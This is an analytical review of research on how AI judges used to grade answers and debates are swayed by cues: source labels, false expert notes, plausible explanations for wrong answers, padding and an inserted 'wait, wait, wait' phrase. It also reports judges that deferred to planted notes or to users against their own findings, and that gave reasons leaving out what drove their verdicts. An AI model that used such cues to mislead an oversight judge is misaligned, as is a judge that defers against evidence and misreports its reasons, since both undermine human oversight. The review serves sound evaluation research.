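### How an opponent can inform while style still tilts the verdict

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Carro and colleagues compared the same people before and after a debate and did not change the debaters' style. Liu and colleagues compared people who had read different versions of a debate, and did not test what they would have decided without one. Readers were 51 percent accurate on plain debates, which suggests that those debates taught them little, but a reader with no debate would not have known who the suspects were.

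An opponent could also draw on what readers already knew in one study but not in the other. In the sample debate that Carro and colleagues print, one side points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other maintains that no reliable supersonic airliner ever existed. Many readers will have heard of Concorde and can settle the question from memory once someone mentions it. A consultant defending the false statement could leave Concorde out. In the detective debates, a debater could not remind readers of any fact they already knew.

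Comparing the two estimates can only illustrate how both effects could operate in one debate, because the readers and the materials differed. An accuracy of 59 percent after a debate corresponds to a lead of about 0.35 for the right side on the logit scale, and the planted rhetoric had an effect of 0.37.

| Who uses the rhetoric | Verdicts for the right side |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 59% |
| Right side only | 67% |
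| Wrong side only | 50% |
| Both sides | 59% |

Rhetoric used only by the wrong side cancels everything readers gained from the debate. The advantage disappears if both sides use it, which might well happen when two debaters are trained against each other. But the row for that case is based on the assumption that readers can still follow the arguments equally well when both sides use jargon and padding, and the PCB trial gives reason to doubt this. Liu and colleagues had no debates in which both sides used a technique, so the assumption remains untested.

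Both studies fell short of Irving and Askell's conditions for a useful experiment. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy, and warned that it may appear to win against debaters who have not learned to lie well. The debaters in both studies had no training in debate. Irving and Askell also wanted the judge to have some facts she could check, because otherwise her verdict depends on whom she believes. Readers of the detective debates had no such facts, and readers of the science debates could check claims only against what they remembered.

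In an informal debate about theoretical computer science that the researchers ran themselves, the lay judge picked the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised this. Letting the judge ask questions in a second debate fixed the problem. Neither 2026 study let its debate readers ask questions.

A better debate would therefore let the rater with the two medicines question both sides and look up their claims. If one debater claims that the drugs are safe together, the other could direct her to the relevant entry in an interaction database. Even if the first debater's answer is polished, she could read the entry that contradicts it in a few minutes without knowing any pharmacology.

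## Source labels and fast AI judges: the same answer under different names

A language model often does the rater's job because it can compare two answers about the medicines in seconds. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, September 2025) tested whether such a judge favours an answer because of the name attached to it. The test covered two models in wide use at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 collection and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark.

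People had written all the texts, but the researchers sometimes told the judges otherwise. They labelled each text with a sentence such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." Other labels credited a human author, a language model or an unknown source, and a separate set dated the text to 1950 or 2025. The judges saw each pair twice, with the texts in the same order and the labels swapped.

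Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap, but they calculate it by subtracting one overall rate from another. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 percent of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the second answer to an unknown source, and 44 percent of the time with the labels reversed, a difference of 18 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation, so the true share of changed verdicts may be higher.

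| Verdict shift in percentage points | GPT-4o, facts | Gemini, facts | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Every difference is in the same direction, so the labels almost certainly had some effect. The full ranking of experts, humans, language models and unknown authors, from highest to lowest, is less certain. None of the four differences between the language model and unknown author labels exceeds five points, and with 100 pairs, a five-point shift could not reach significance even if every changed verdict went in the same direction. The expert label's top rank depends on one model and one set of questions.

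Swapping the labels changes both sides at once, so the expert label moved verdicts about 9 points towards the answer it was attached to. This is close to the effect of planted rhetoric in the detective debates, though the materials were very different.

The labels also had an effect that the verdict shift rate doesn't measure. Gemini chose the first story about 82 percent of the time when the labels were "human" and "unknown", in either order, but about 55 percent when they were "language model" and "unknown". The stories and their order stayed the same. In the earlier formula, changing which pair of labels was used seems to have altered a, the general lean towards one side, more than swapping the labels within a pair altered the verdicts.

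### Reasons that leave out the label

The judges also gave a short reason for each verdict. They wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned a label. But the instructions asked for the verdict first, so these reasons were justifications for a choice already made, much like the thoughts people listed in Tetlock's experiments after giving an opinion.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026), a follow-up, tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, with more kinds of label. The judges mentioned the source in at most 2 percent of their reasons. They mentioned some other labels far more often, especially on factual questions. On those questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57 percent of its reasons, and the date labels still shifted its choices by 32 points. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons,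 but the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

A model judge's explanations don't reliably show whether a source label affected its verdict, because the judge can follow a label without mentioning it or mention one it didn't follow. An organiser who wants to know whether labels have an effect has to swap them and compare the verdicts.

### What could stand in for motivation and ability

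The Carnegie Commission's name mainly swayed students who had no stake in the exam. Unlike that study, *The Silent Judge* didn't vary the strength of the arguments or anything resembling motivation or ability, so it doesn't test the dual-process theories.

Following the labels was sometimes reasonable. Nobody told the judges that the labels were false, experts tend to give better answers to factual questions, and an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. The author's identity is a poorer guide to a story's quality, which makes Gemini's 22-point shift harder to defend.

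The closest thing a model has to human motivation is whatever makes it work harder on a verdict, such as an instruction that the decision matters, training that rewarded accuracy, or a higher limit on reasoning tokens (text that a model writes for itself before answering). Its ability depends on what it learned in training, and on whether it can see the relevant evidence and use tools to check it. An experimenter can vary all of these and test whether the weight the model gives to arguments and cues changes as it does in people.

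Even if source labels did change a fast AI judge's verdicts, the process could differ from the one in people. Both theories explain people's reliance on cues partly by the effort it saves. A standard language model that answers immediately does roughly the same amount of computation for each word whether or not a label decides its verdict, so it saves no effort by relying on the label. It may favour answers attributed to experts because the texts it learned from treat such answers as better, or because human raters rewarded earlier answers that deferred to experts.

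The order of the text matters too. The printed instructions for *The Silent Judge* put the labels after both answers. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, so a label at the end can affect only what the model does after it has processed the answers. By contrast, readers who knew from the start that *Consumer Reports* had praised the answering machine could interpret each ambiguous argument with that in mind. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a study of how models revise their decisions, treats source credibility as a feature of the prompt, without claiming that it persuades models as it does people.

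### The same labels for people and models

A direct comparison found a much larger label effect in people than in AI models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (May 2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma. Each participant read that all the comments came from one kind of author (a human, an AI, or one helped by the other) or read nothing about the source. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels.

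On a five-point scale, people who saw no label gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40, while people who believed that a human had written them gave 3.35. Ratings of the sound comments averaged 3.84 and hardly varied with the label, so the gap between good and bad reasoning shrank from about 1.4 points with no label to about 0.5 with the "human" label. Participants who saw the "human" or "human with AI assistance" label also finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the others. These labels seem to have acted as cues that made people read less carefully, as the sufficiency principle would suggest, although time is only a rough sign of elaboration. Oddly, people who saw no label presumably assumed that humans wrote the comments, yet they judged the fallacies as harshly as people who thought an AI had written them.

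The gap between the models' scores for sound and fallacious comments did not depend on the label (F = 1.22, against 97.14 for people). Averaged across labels, the gap was 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. People who saw no label separated good reasoning from bad better than any of the models, while people who saw the "human" label did worse than all three.

Progress between model generations cannot fully explain why these judges resisted labels, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is in both studies. A likelier reason is that Nahar and colleagues showed the model one comment and one label at a time, while in *The Silent Judge* it had to choose between two texts with contrasting labels. The questions also differed. Whether an argument is a false dilemma does not depend on who made it, whereas an expert's answer to a factual question is more likely to be true.

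### False notes from experts

Other tests from 2026 attribute a verdict to a source, which is a stronger cue than authorship. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (February 2026) reports that a prior answer shifted models more when researchers attributed it to human experts than when they attributed it to friends or other models. The expert label increased the influence of both right and wrong answers.

In November, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, reported on four judges that could check the facts themselves, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, both newer than the judges in *The Silent Judge*. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task such as moving 200 rows of data into a new database, and they could open the database and count the rows. Brown and colleagues then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and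 reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. Depending on the judge and the type of task, the note overturned up to 40 percent of correct verdicts. A few might have changed on a second run even without the note, though the researchers limited this by taking the majority of three runs each time.

They also varied the note, using Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The effect was largest when the note cited a domain expert and smallest when it cited an earlier model judge, and more confident wording made it larger. A note that named a source but made no claim had no more effect than a meaningless note of the same length, so for this judge, credibility mattered as a reason to believe a particular claim.

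The two Claude judges failed in a way that fits neither theory well. According to another model that compared the records, in 67 to 75 percent of their harmful reversals they had investigated, stated the right conclusion in their own words and then deferred to the expert. Under Chaiken's attenuation hypothesis, the note should have lost influence once they had reached that conclusion. The judges may have deferred partly out of obedience, taking the note as a hint about the answer their users wanted. The note had about twice as much effect in the standing instructions or the user's final message as it did when the researchers inserted it into the record under review.

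### Readier to accept, or worse at telling

When a cue leads a judge to accept more wrong answers, it may have made the judge more lenient, or it may have made the judge less able to tell right from wrong. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of how correct each answer seems and accepts the answers whose impressions clear a bar. Right answers make better impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the height of the bar, with zero halfway between the averages and negative values for a lenient judge. (This c is unrelated to the weight on cues in the earlier formula.)

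Both follow from the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, W, and the share of right answers that it rejects, R:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(16%) is about −1. Suppose a judge starts by rejecting 69 percent of wrong answers and 31 percent of right ones. Someone then adds a persuasive explanation to every answer, and the judge rejects only 50 percent of the wrong ones. This drop could happen in two ways.

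| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Explanations lower the bar | 50% | 16% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Explanations blur the difference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If the judge has only lowered its bar for accepting answers, an organiser can restore the first row's results by raising the bar, for example by telling the judge to be stricter. Strictness doesn't help if the judge has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge with d′ = 0 that rejects 69 percent of wrong answers also rejects 69 percent of right answers, and the only remedy is better evidence or a better judge.

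### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made these measurements in October 2026 on 14 models that can read images. They included recent models such as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason as little as their makers allow. Each judge saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The pictures were medical images, charts and scenes that tend to make models see things that are not there. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

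When wrong answers came with no explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of them on average. A plain justification of 80 to 100 words lowered the rejection rate to 29.7 percent. Step-by-step reasoning had about the same effect (28.6 percent), and so did arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, from flattery to threats (29.9 percent). Explanations with more persuasive rhetoric were no better at getting wrong answers accepted than those with less.

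The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6 percent with a plain justification compared with 23.3 percent without one. The criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, so on average explanations made the judges more willing to accept an answer. Discriminability showed no clear change, but the evidence that it held steady is weaker. The average rejection rates imply a d′ of only about 0.5 without explanations, and the 95 percent interval for its change under plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a loss of nearly a third is possible.

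Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3 percent, because the extra right answers that the judges accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. An organiser who tracks only accuracy would not notice that a judge now accepts 70 percent of wrong answers.

The judges used the content of these explanations, not just a cue of the "argument length equals argument strength" kind. They became slightly stricter when Cai and colleagues substituted vague text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing about the picture. They became much stricter, and rejected 54 percent of the right answers, when the explanation was borrowed from a different question. The judges noticed whether an explanation supported the answer but were much worse at noticing whether it matched the picture. The Nijmegen students, who accepted flawed evidence for the exam, made a similar mistake.

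The measured bar could be lower because an explanation makes the judge more lenient, or because it makes every answer look better to a judge whose standards stay the same. The second possibility would be closer to Chaiken's bias hypothesis. The measurements can't distinguish the two, because both produce the same values of d′ and c.

For a developer who trains on comparisons, the distinction matters less than whether both answers have explanations. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a boost that every explained answer receives cancels when both answers are explained. If only one is explained, the boost favours it. The boost also doesn't cancel when a judge scores answers one at a time, so a system that explains all its answers will appear more accurate than it is.

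Knowing the answer helped the judges somewhat. On 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93 percent of the time when asked directly, persuasive explanations for wrong answers reduced rejections from 84 to 77 percent. That drop is about half the size of the one on the harder questions, but only about a third smaller after conversion with z, which allows for the higher starting point. The theories predict a smaller drop for more able judges, though the easy set also used different questions and deliberately invented wrong answers.

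Explanations did not make two of the judges more lenient on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter when given any explanation, even the empty one, and GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on a separate set of questions about everyday photographs, explanations misled Luna too.

### Raising the bar again

If the problem is that judges set a lower bar for accepting answers, telling them to be stricter should help, and on average it did. When Cai and colleagues told ten of the judges to be conservative in accepting answers, the judges rejected 25 percent more of the wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. Telling them to work out their own answer first increased these rejections by 13 percent. The results varied widely between models, with the conservative instruction raising one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowering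 another's by 1, so an organiser would have to test it on the judge she plans to use.

Even where strictness helps, it doesn't catch every error. Of the wrong answers they had first rated "definitely incorrect", judges rated 23 percent "definitely correct" after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 7 percent after the empty one. A judge that accepted only answers it rated "definitely correct" would still let those through. Strictness also doesn't help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. That depends on evidence, and replacing the pictures with blank images lowered discriminability in 40 of 44 comparisons. A model judging the answers about the two medicines might need both a higher bar, because each answer comes with an argument for it, and an interaction database, because it cannot otherwise tell which argument is true.

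### Claims the judge already believes

A model can also use its own beliefs as a shortcut, rather than a cue from the answer or its source. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports that a model rates arguments by whether the model agrees with the conclusion. The study's 27,756 arguments take different sides on matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation. A bare assertion that matched a model's trained beliefs scored higher than a well-made argument against them, even when the model was told to judge only the rhetoric. In 88 percent of the failures the researchers analysed, the model had inflated a rating because of its beliefs.

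Johnson and Eagly found in their review that people do something similar when an issue touches their values. People probably do this because they want to defend a position. A model may simply fail to distinguish true claims from well-argued ones, since both usually earn approval in training.

Relying on prior beliefs is often a sensible way to reach the right verdict, and a judge should mark down eloquent misinformation. But when a belief is wrong, the judge undervalues the arguments that could correct it. If a model learned outdated advice about the two medicines, a debater who presents the new evidence well could still lose to one who merely repeats the old advice. Any such effect would also make cues look weak, because a judge whose verdicts follow its beliefs will seem to resist names and polish even though it isn't weighing arguments either.

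### Judges that good advocates can sway

The same ambiguity affects *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), a study of legal disputes first released in April 2026 and later extended. It used 15 appeals that had divided the judges of American, English or Irish courts, so neither side was clearly right. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and twenty AI judges, which differed in model or reasoning setting, then decided the cases. Each advocate argued both sides equally often, so if a judge ignored the quality of advocacy, each advocate would win about half the time.

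All twenty judges were persuadable. Averaged over all pairings, the better advocate won 58 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won 63 to 91 percent of cases against the weakest.

Models can be hard to persuade for different reasons. GPT-5-nano, a small model, was among the least persuadable when set to minimal reasoning, and so was the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 58 percent of cases, about as often as chance would predict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had by then replaced Gemini 3 Pro, changed 11 percent. Given an argument for only one side, GPT-5-nano abandoned its original view 82 percent of the time and Gemini at most 11 percent. Gemini seems to have held a view of its own, while GPT-5-nano could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker.

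The setting also affected how easily judges changed their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, changed its verdict 11 percent of the time when it read a one-sided argument, and 55 percent of the time when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Since the argument was the same, the difference looks like deference to the user.

The advocate effect can reflect both arguments and cues, because a better advocate may find better points or merely express them better. To separate content from style, the researchers set an advocate that had seen the real lawyers' arguments against a copy of itself that had not. The informed copy won more often in all eight contests, but usually by a small margin, and only one result was statistically significant on its own. Content therefore had some effect, but the test does not measure how much style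 added. Two law graduates were little help as a standard because they agreed on which argument was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs.

All four Qwen set-ups and GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning significantly favoured the side that made more arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning favoured the side that made fewer. This split resembles the 1984 experiment in which a large number of weak arguments seemed to impress only readers with no stake. But Claude typically made more arguments than the other three advocates, so a judge that favoured Claude's writing for other reasons would also appear to favour more arguments. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by adding weak points to one advocate's case and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

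## Does more thinking free AI judges from cues?

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and developers can turn this reasoning on or off or ask for more of it. If this reasoning affects a model as elaboration affects a person, more of it should give arguments more weight and cues less, so q should rise and c should fall in the earlier formula.

Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee elaboration, which means thinking about the merits of an answer. A model could write a thousand reasoning tokens about an answer's tidy headings. Its reasoning text may also leave out what decided the verdict. The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested followed source labels without ever mentioning them.

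### A small judge with its reasoning on and off

The best evidence for the prediction comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The study tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on and off. The weights and prompt stayed the same, so the two modes differed in little besides the reasoning. Each model chose one response from each pair in RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better response is labelled. The pairs covered ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning problems.

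With reasoning on, the largest model's average accuracy rose from 79 to 90 percent, using 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt instead used 8.2 times the computation and added only 4.5 points.

Jayarao and colleagues then tested the largest model for bias on a sample of 1,000 pairs. In one test, they swapped the order of the responses. In another, they added a sentence saying that 90 percent of people preferred one of them. In other tests, the added sentence named an author such as ChatGPT or a human expert, gave the author's social group, or mentioned something irrelevant, such as volunteering at an animal shelter. In the last test, another model padded the worse response. The table shows how often the judge's verdict stayed the same.

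| Change to the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| False majority | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Named author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author's social group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant detail | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse response padded | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning made the judge more consistent in every test. Padding remained the most effective cue and still changed about one verdict in six.

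A cue of constant weight changes fewer verdicts when the judge is more often right, so these figures don't show that the cues' weight fell. A cue that shifts this judge 0.5 logits toward the wrong response would lower its accuracy by 9 points with reasoning off (from 79 to 70 percent) but by only 6 with reasoning on (from 90 to 84 percent).

The results by category mostly fit this explanation. On reasoning problems, turning reasoning on raised the judge's accuracy from 77 to 96 percent and its consistency after a swap from 76 to 96 percent. On ordinary chat, where the judge was already right 95 percent of the time, reasoning barely changed either measure. Difficult chat is an exception, because accuracy rose by 19 points but naming an author changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning on than off.

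The smallest model gained nothing from reasoning on the difficult chat and safety pairs, where it scored 47 and 48 percent. Jayarao and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing. But 7 and 4 percent of its replies contained no usable verdict, and if those were counted as errors, guessing on the rest would give almost exactly these scores. Under both theories, more effort should not help a judge that lacks the ability to use it.

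On safety, written criteria helped more than reasoning. A list of what makes a good refusal raised the largest model from 84 to 95 percent with reasoning off, while reasoning without the list raised it to 88 percent. Telling the judge what a safe answer must contain might similarly improve its verdicts on the two medicines more than having it reason.

### False majorities and invented experts

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained to reason, with their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and the original Llama 3.3. The models chose between responses from four datasets of human preferences and answered ten-option questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The researchers added statements that most people, or an authority, supported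 the wrong answer.

The table gives the average accuracy that each model lost, in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasons) | Llama 3.3 | Llama trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, preference pairs | 33 | 21 | 37 | 28 |
| False authority, factual questions | 22 | 11 | 14 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resisted the false majority no better than other models on preference pairs. Within each pair of related models, though, the reasoning model lost fewer points. Their conclusion makes more sense given GPT-4o, which doesn't write out reasoning and lost only 7 points. Reasoning may have helped, but it mattered less than which company trained the model.

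They also conclude that reasoning models were more robust on factual questions. That holds for DeepSeek-R1 but not for the Llama model, which lost more accuracy to a false authority after being trained to reason. R1's advantage also depended on the subject. In mathematics, the false authority cut R1's accuracy from 94 to 91 percent and V3's from 60 to 33 percent. R1 also lost less in chemistry, though the gap was smaller. In history and psychology, where the two models started within a few points of each other, they lost almost the same amount of accuracy.

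A likely reason is that R1 can work through a calculation and find that the authority is wrong, but reasoning adds little to what a model remembers about a historical event. If so, reasoning helped by raising the judge's ability to check claims, and the authority remained as persuasive as before where the judge could not check them. But R1 and V3 also differ in their training, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning less well than switching one model's reasoning on and off would.

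Reasoning models had a clearer advantage under distraction in one collection of preference pairs. Attaching an irrelevant sentence to the better response lowered V3's accuracy from 70 to 40 percent and R1's from 68 to 56 percent.

The DeepSeek models also tended to prefer whichever response came last. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models treated earlier text as preliminary thinking and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, and the models chose the later one more often. The phrase contains no argument, so it worked as a cue that thinking had taken place. V3 responded to it too, which suggests that the weakness comes from the models' shared training data rather than from reasoning before a verdict.

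### Decisions with more and less reasoning

The most direct test of the prediction, and the least favourable to it, is *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026). Kraishan gave seven models 30 short management decisions, five for each of six kinds of bias, and made 12,350 calls in total. Each decision had two versions with the same relevant facts, but one version added something that shouldn't matter, such as an arbitrary number (an anchor), a description in terms of gains or losses, or an earlier commitment.

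Models answered by choosing a point on a scale of 7 or 11 options, ten times per version. Kraishan scored the shift as

s = k × (μT − μC) / (n − 1)

where μT and μC are the average choices with and without the added feature, n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually show. If an anchor moves the average choice from 5 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, s is 0.16, which is about the average Kraishan found for anchoring.

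He asked the reasoning models for at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many they actually wrote.

| Average tokens written | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude kept to the reasoning limits and wrote more as they rose, though it never came near the higher ones. The service that passed on the requests turned any positive limit for GPT-5.1 into the same effort level, so its reasoning stayed the same length. The other two models overran the limits, and their reasoning couldn't be switched off. A researcher who recorded only the requests would have wrongly believed that GPT-5.1's reasoning had grown eightfold.

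Kraishan therefore examined how bias varied with the number of tokens written. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. The reasoning models' bias scores were also 0.031 further from zero than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, though this difference could easily be due to chance (95 percent interval −0.010 to 0.074).

Claude's null result is fairly good evidence that more reasoning didn't greatly reduce its bias. Its bias rose by 0.003 for each doubling of tokens (t = 0.91), and the implied confidence interval allows a total fall of only about 0.03 between no reasoning and 620 tokens. Bias scores in the other three families averaged 0.24 to 0.30, so a reduction by half in Claude would probably have shown up.

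The scores are a rough measure of bias. Kraishan ignored their sign when he tested whether bias fell, so random variation between ten answers counts as bias and keeps the score above zero. The largest shift, −0.59, was for loss aversion, and he notes that a model choosing the option with the highest expected value would produce such a shift. In that case the measure counts sensible choices as bias, and more reasoning shouldn't reduce them.

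Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that moved models in the same direction as people, and it is the one most like a cue in a judging task. Extra reasoning did not reliably change it either, but with only five decisions, the test could have missed a modest effect.

### What could explain the disagreement

Kraishan looked for a gradual effect, but like Jayarao and colleagues, he also switched reasoning on and off. He did this in Claude and GPT-5.1 with the weights unchanged, and their bias didn't fall, so the difference in method can't account for the disagreement.

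The narrow range of reasoning in his experiment is a better reason for caution about large budgets. None of his models averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any decision, so he has no evidence about a judge that writes 20,000. But that range doesn't explain why the Qwen judge improved, because a moderate amount of reasoning was enough to improve its verdicts. Reasoning less than doubled that judge's computation, which implies that it wrote roughly as much as it had read.

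How the researchers measured bias matters more. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each unchanged prompt twice and subtract the changes that occur anyway:

excess = changes after adding the cue − changes after repeating the prompt

With a false majority, the Qwen judge changed 13.5 percent of its verdicts without reasoning and 8.2 percent with it. Jayarao and colleagues don't report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated, so we can't tell from their data how much of the improvement was resistance to the cue. If, hypothetically, repetition alone changed 8 percent of verdicts without reasoning and 3 percent with it, the excess would be 5.5 points without reasoning and 5.2 with it, which is almost the same.

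Lukassen and colleagues compare judges that write before deciding with judges that write nothing. The second group, eight typed decision models, returns a probability for each answer in a single pass. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, but the 2026 language models, which wrote a short explanation first, hardly did. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

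Writing wasn't the only difference, since developers had also retrained most of the decision models to return probabilities. But those probabilities show how close each verdict was before a cue was added. In most of the tests, the cue mainly flipped close verdicts, as a cue of constant weight would. So if reasoning led a judge to a firmer view, the cue would flip fewer verdicts even if its weight, c, stayed the same.

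The kind of task probably matters too. A judge comparing two solutions to an equation can solve the equation, while a model estimating a figure for an imaginary company has little to rely on except the anchor. The difference between mathematics and history in Wang and colleagues' results also suggests this.

Reasoning doesn't always remove anchoring in judging tasks either. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition, with falls of 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Asking for step-by-step analysis didn't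 reduce the effect in the one combination of model and task where they tried it.

The judges had no information showing that the scores were random, and a real low score would be evidence of a weak text. In closer tests on a few combinations, the presence of an earlier score mattered far more than its size. The models may have treated the score as a sign that someone had already rejected the text, rather than starting from the number and adjusting too little.

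Other research on anchoring is also divided. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models anchored less and one in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring despite step-by-step prompts.

These experiments are evidence that q rises when the judge can work out the answer. They don't show whether c falls, because none of the three main studies varied argument strength and the cue independently. An experimenter could do this with one model by attaching a false majority to either the stronger or the weaker of two answers, making the gap in strength large or small, and switching reasoning on and off. Repeating some prompts unchanged would show how much the verdicts vary by chance.

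### More effort from newer judges

Most tests of 2026 models vary an effort setting and measure accuracy, without adding any cue. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared low and medium effort in ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models marked answers to 600 difficult questions as right or wrong. Effort made almost no difference to accuracy, which averaged 96.5 percent, or to the balance between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

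But the judges had the correct answers in front of them. Checking whether a reply matches a known answer takes little thought, even when the question is hard, so more reasoning could hardly improve their verdicts. The instructions did affect the kind of errors they made. With a bare prompt, 81 percent of the errors came from accepting wrong answers, compared with 52 percent when the prompt included detailed principles and examples.

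Grading mathematical proofs gives a judge more to work out. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's effort setting increased its reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and quadrupled the cost, but agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84 percent. Agreement for the smaller GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72 percent at its lowest setting to 84 percent at its highest. The two models graded different samples, so the matching 84 percent may be a coincidence, but the results suggest that extra reasoning stops helping once a judge has done what it can with a proof.

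What a judge has to check can matter more than how long it thinks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that judges tend to overlook facts missing from AI-written clinical notes. A two-stage procedure that made the judge check facts one by one improved its performance, even with reasoning turned off. Reasoning did seem necessary for identifying facts that were only partly present. In a very small pilot, a judge without reasoning marked every fact as fully present or absent, and used the label "partial" only after the researchers raised its reasoning effort.

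Raising a model's effort setting may not produce much reasoning. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made forced choices in 18 dilemmas, 40 times at each effort level. It wrote no reasoning at the two lowest levels and reasoned in only about a fifth of cases at the highest. Raising the setting did not reduce its tendency to stick to one position on the page, but because the model reasoned so rarely, this is weak evidence about whether reasoning itself would reduce the bias.

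Some biases may also be weaker in recent judges, leaving less for reasoning to correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with their reasoning suppressed and found almost no preference for longer answers. Padding was the strongest cue in the Qwen experiment, but that experiment used different benchmark pairs and a different measure, so the two results don't establish a trend. They are still a reason not to assume that a large 2026 model shares a weakness found in a small 2025 one.

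### A debate judge with less room to think

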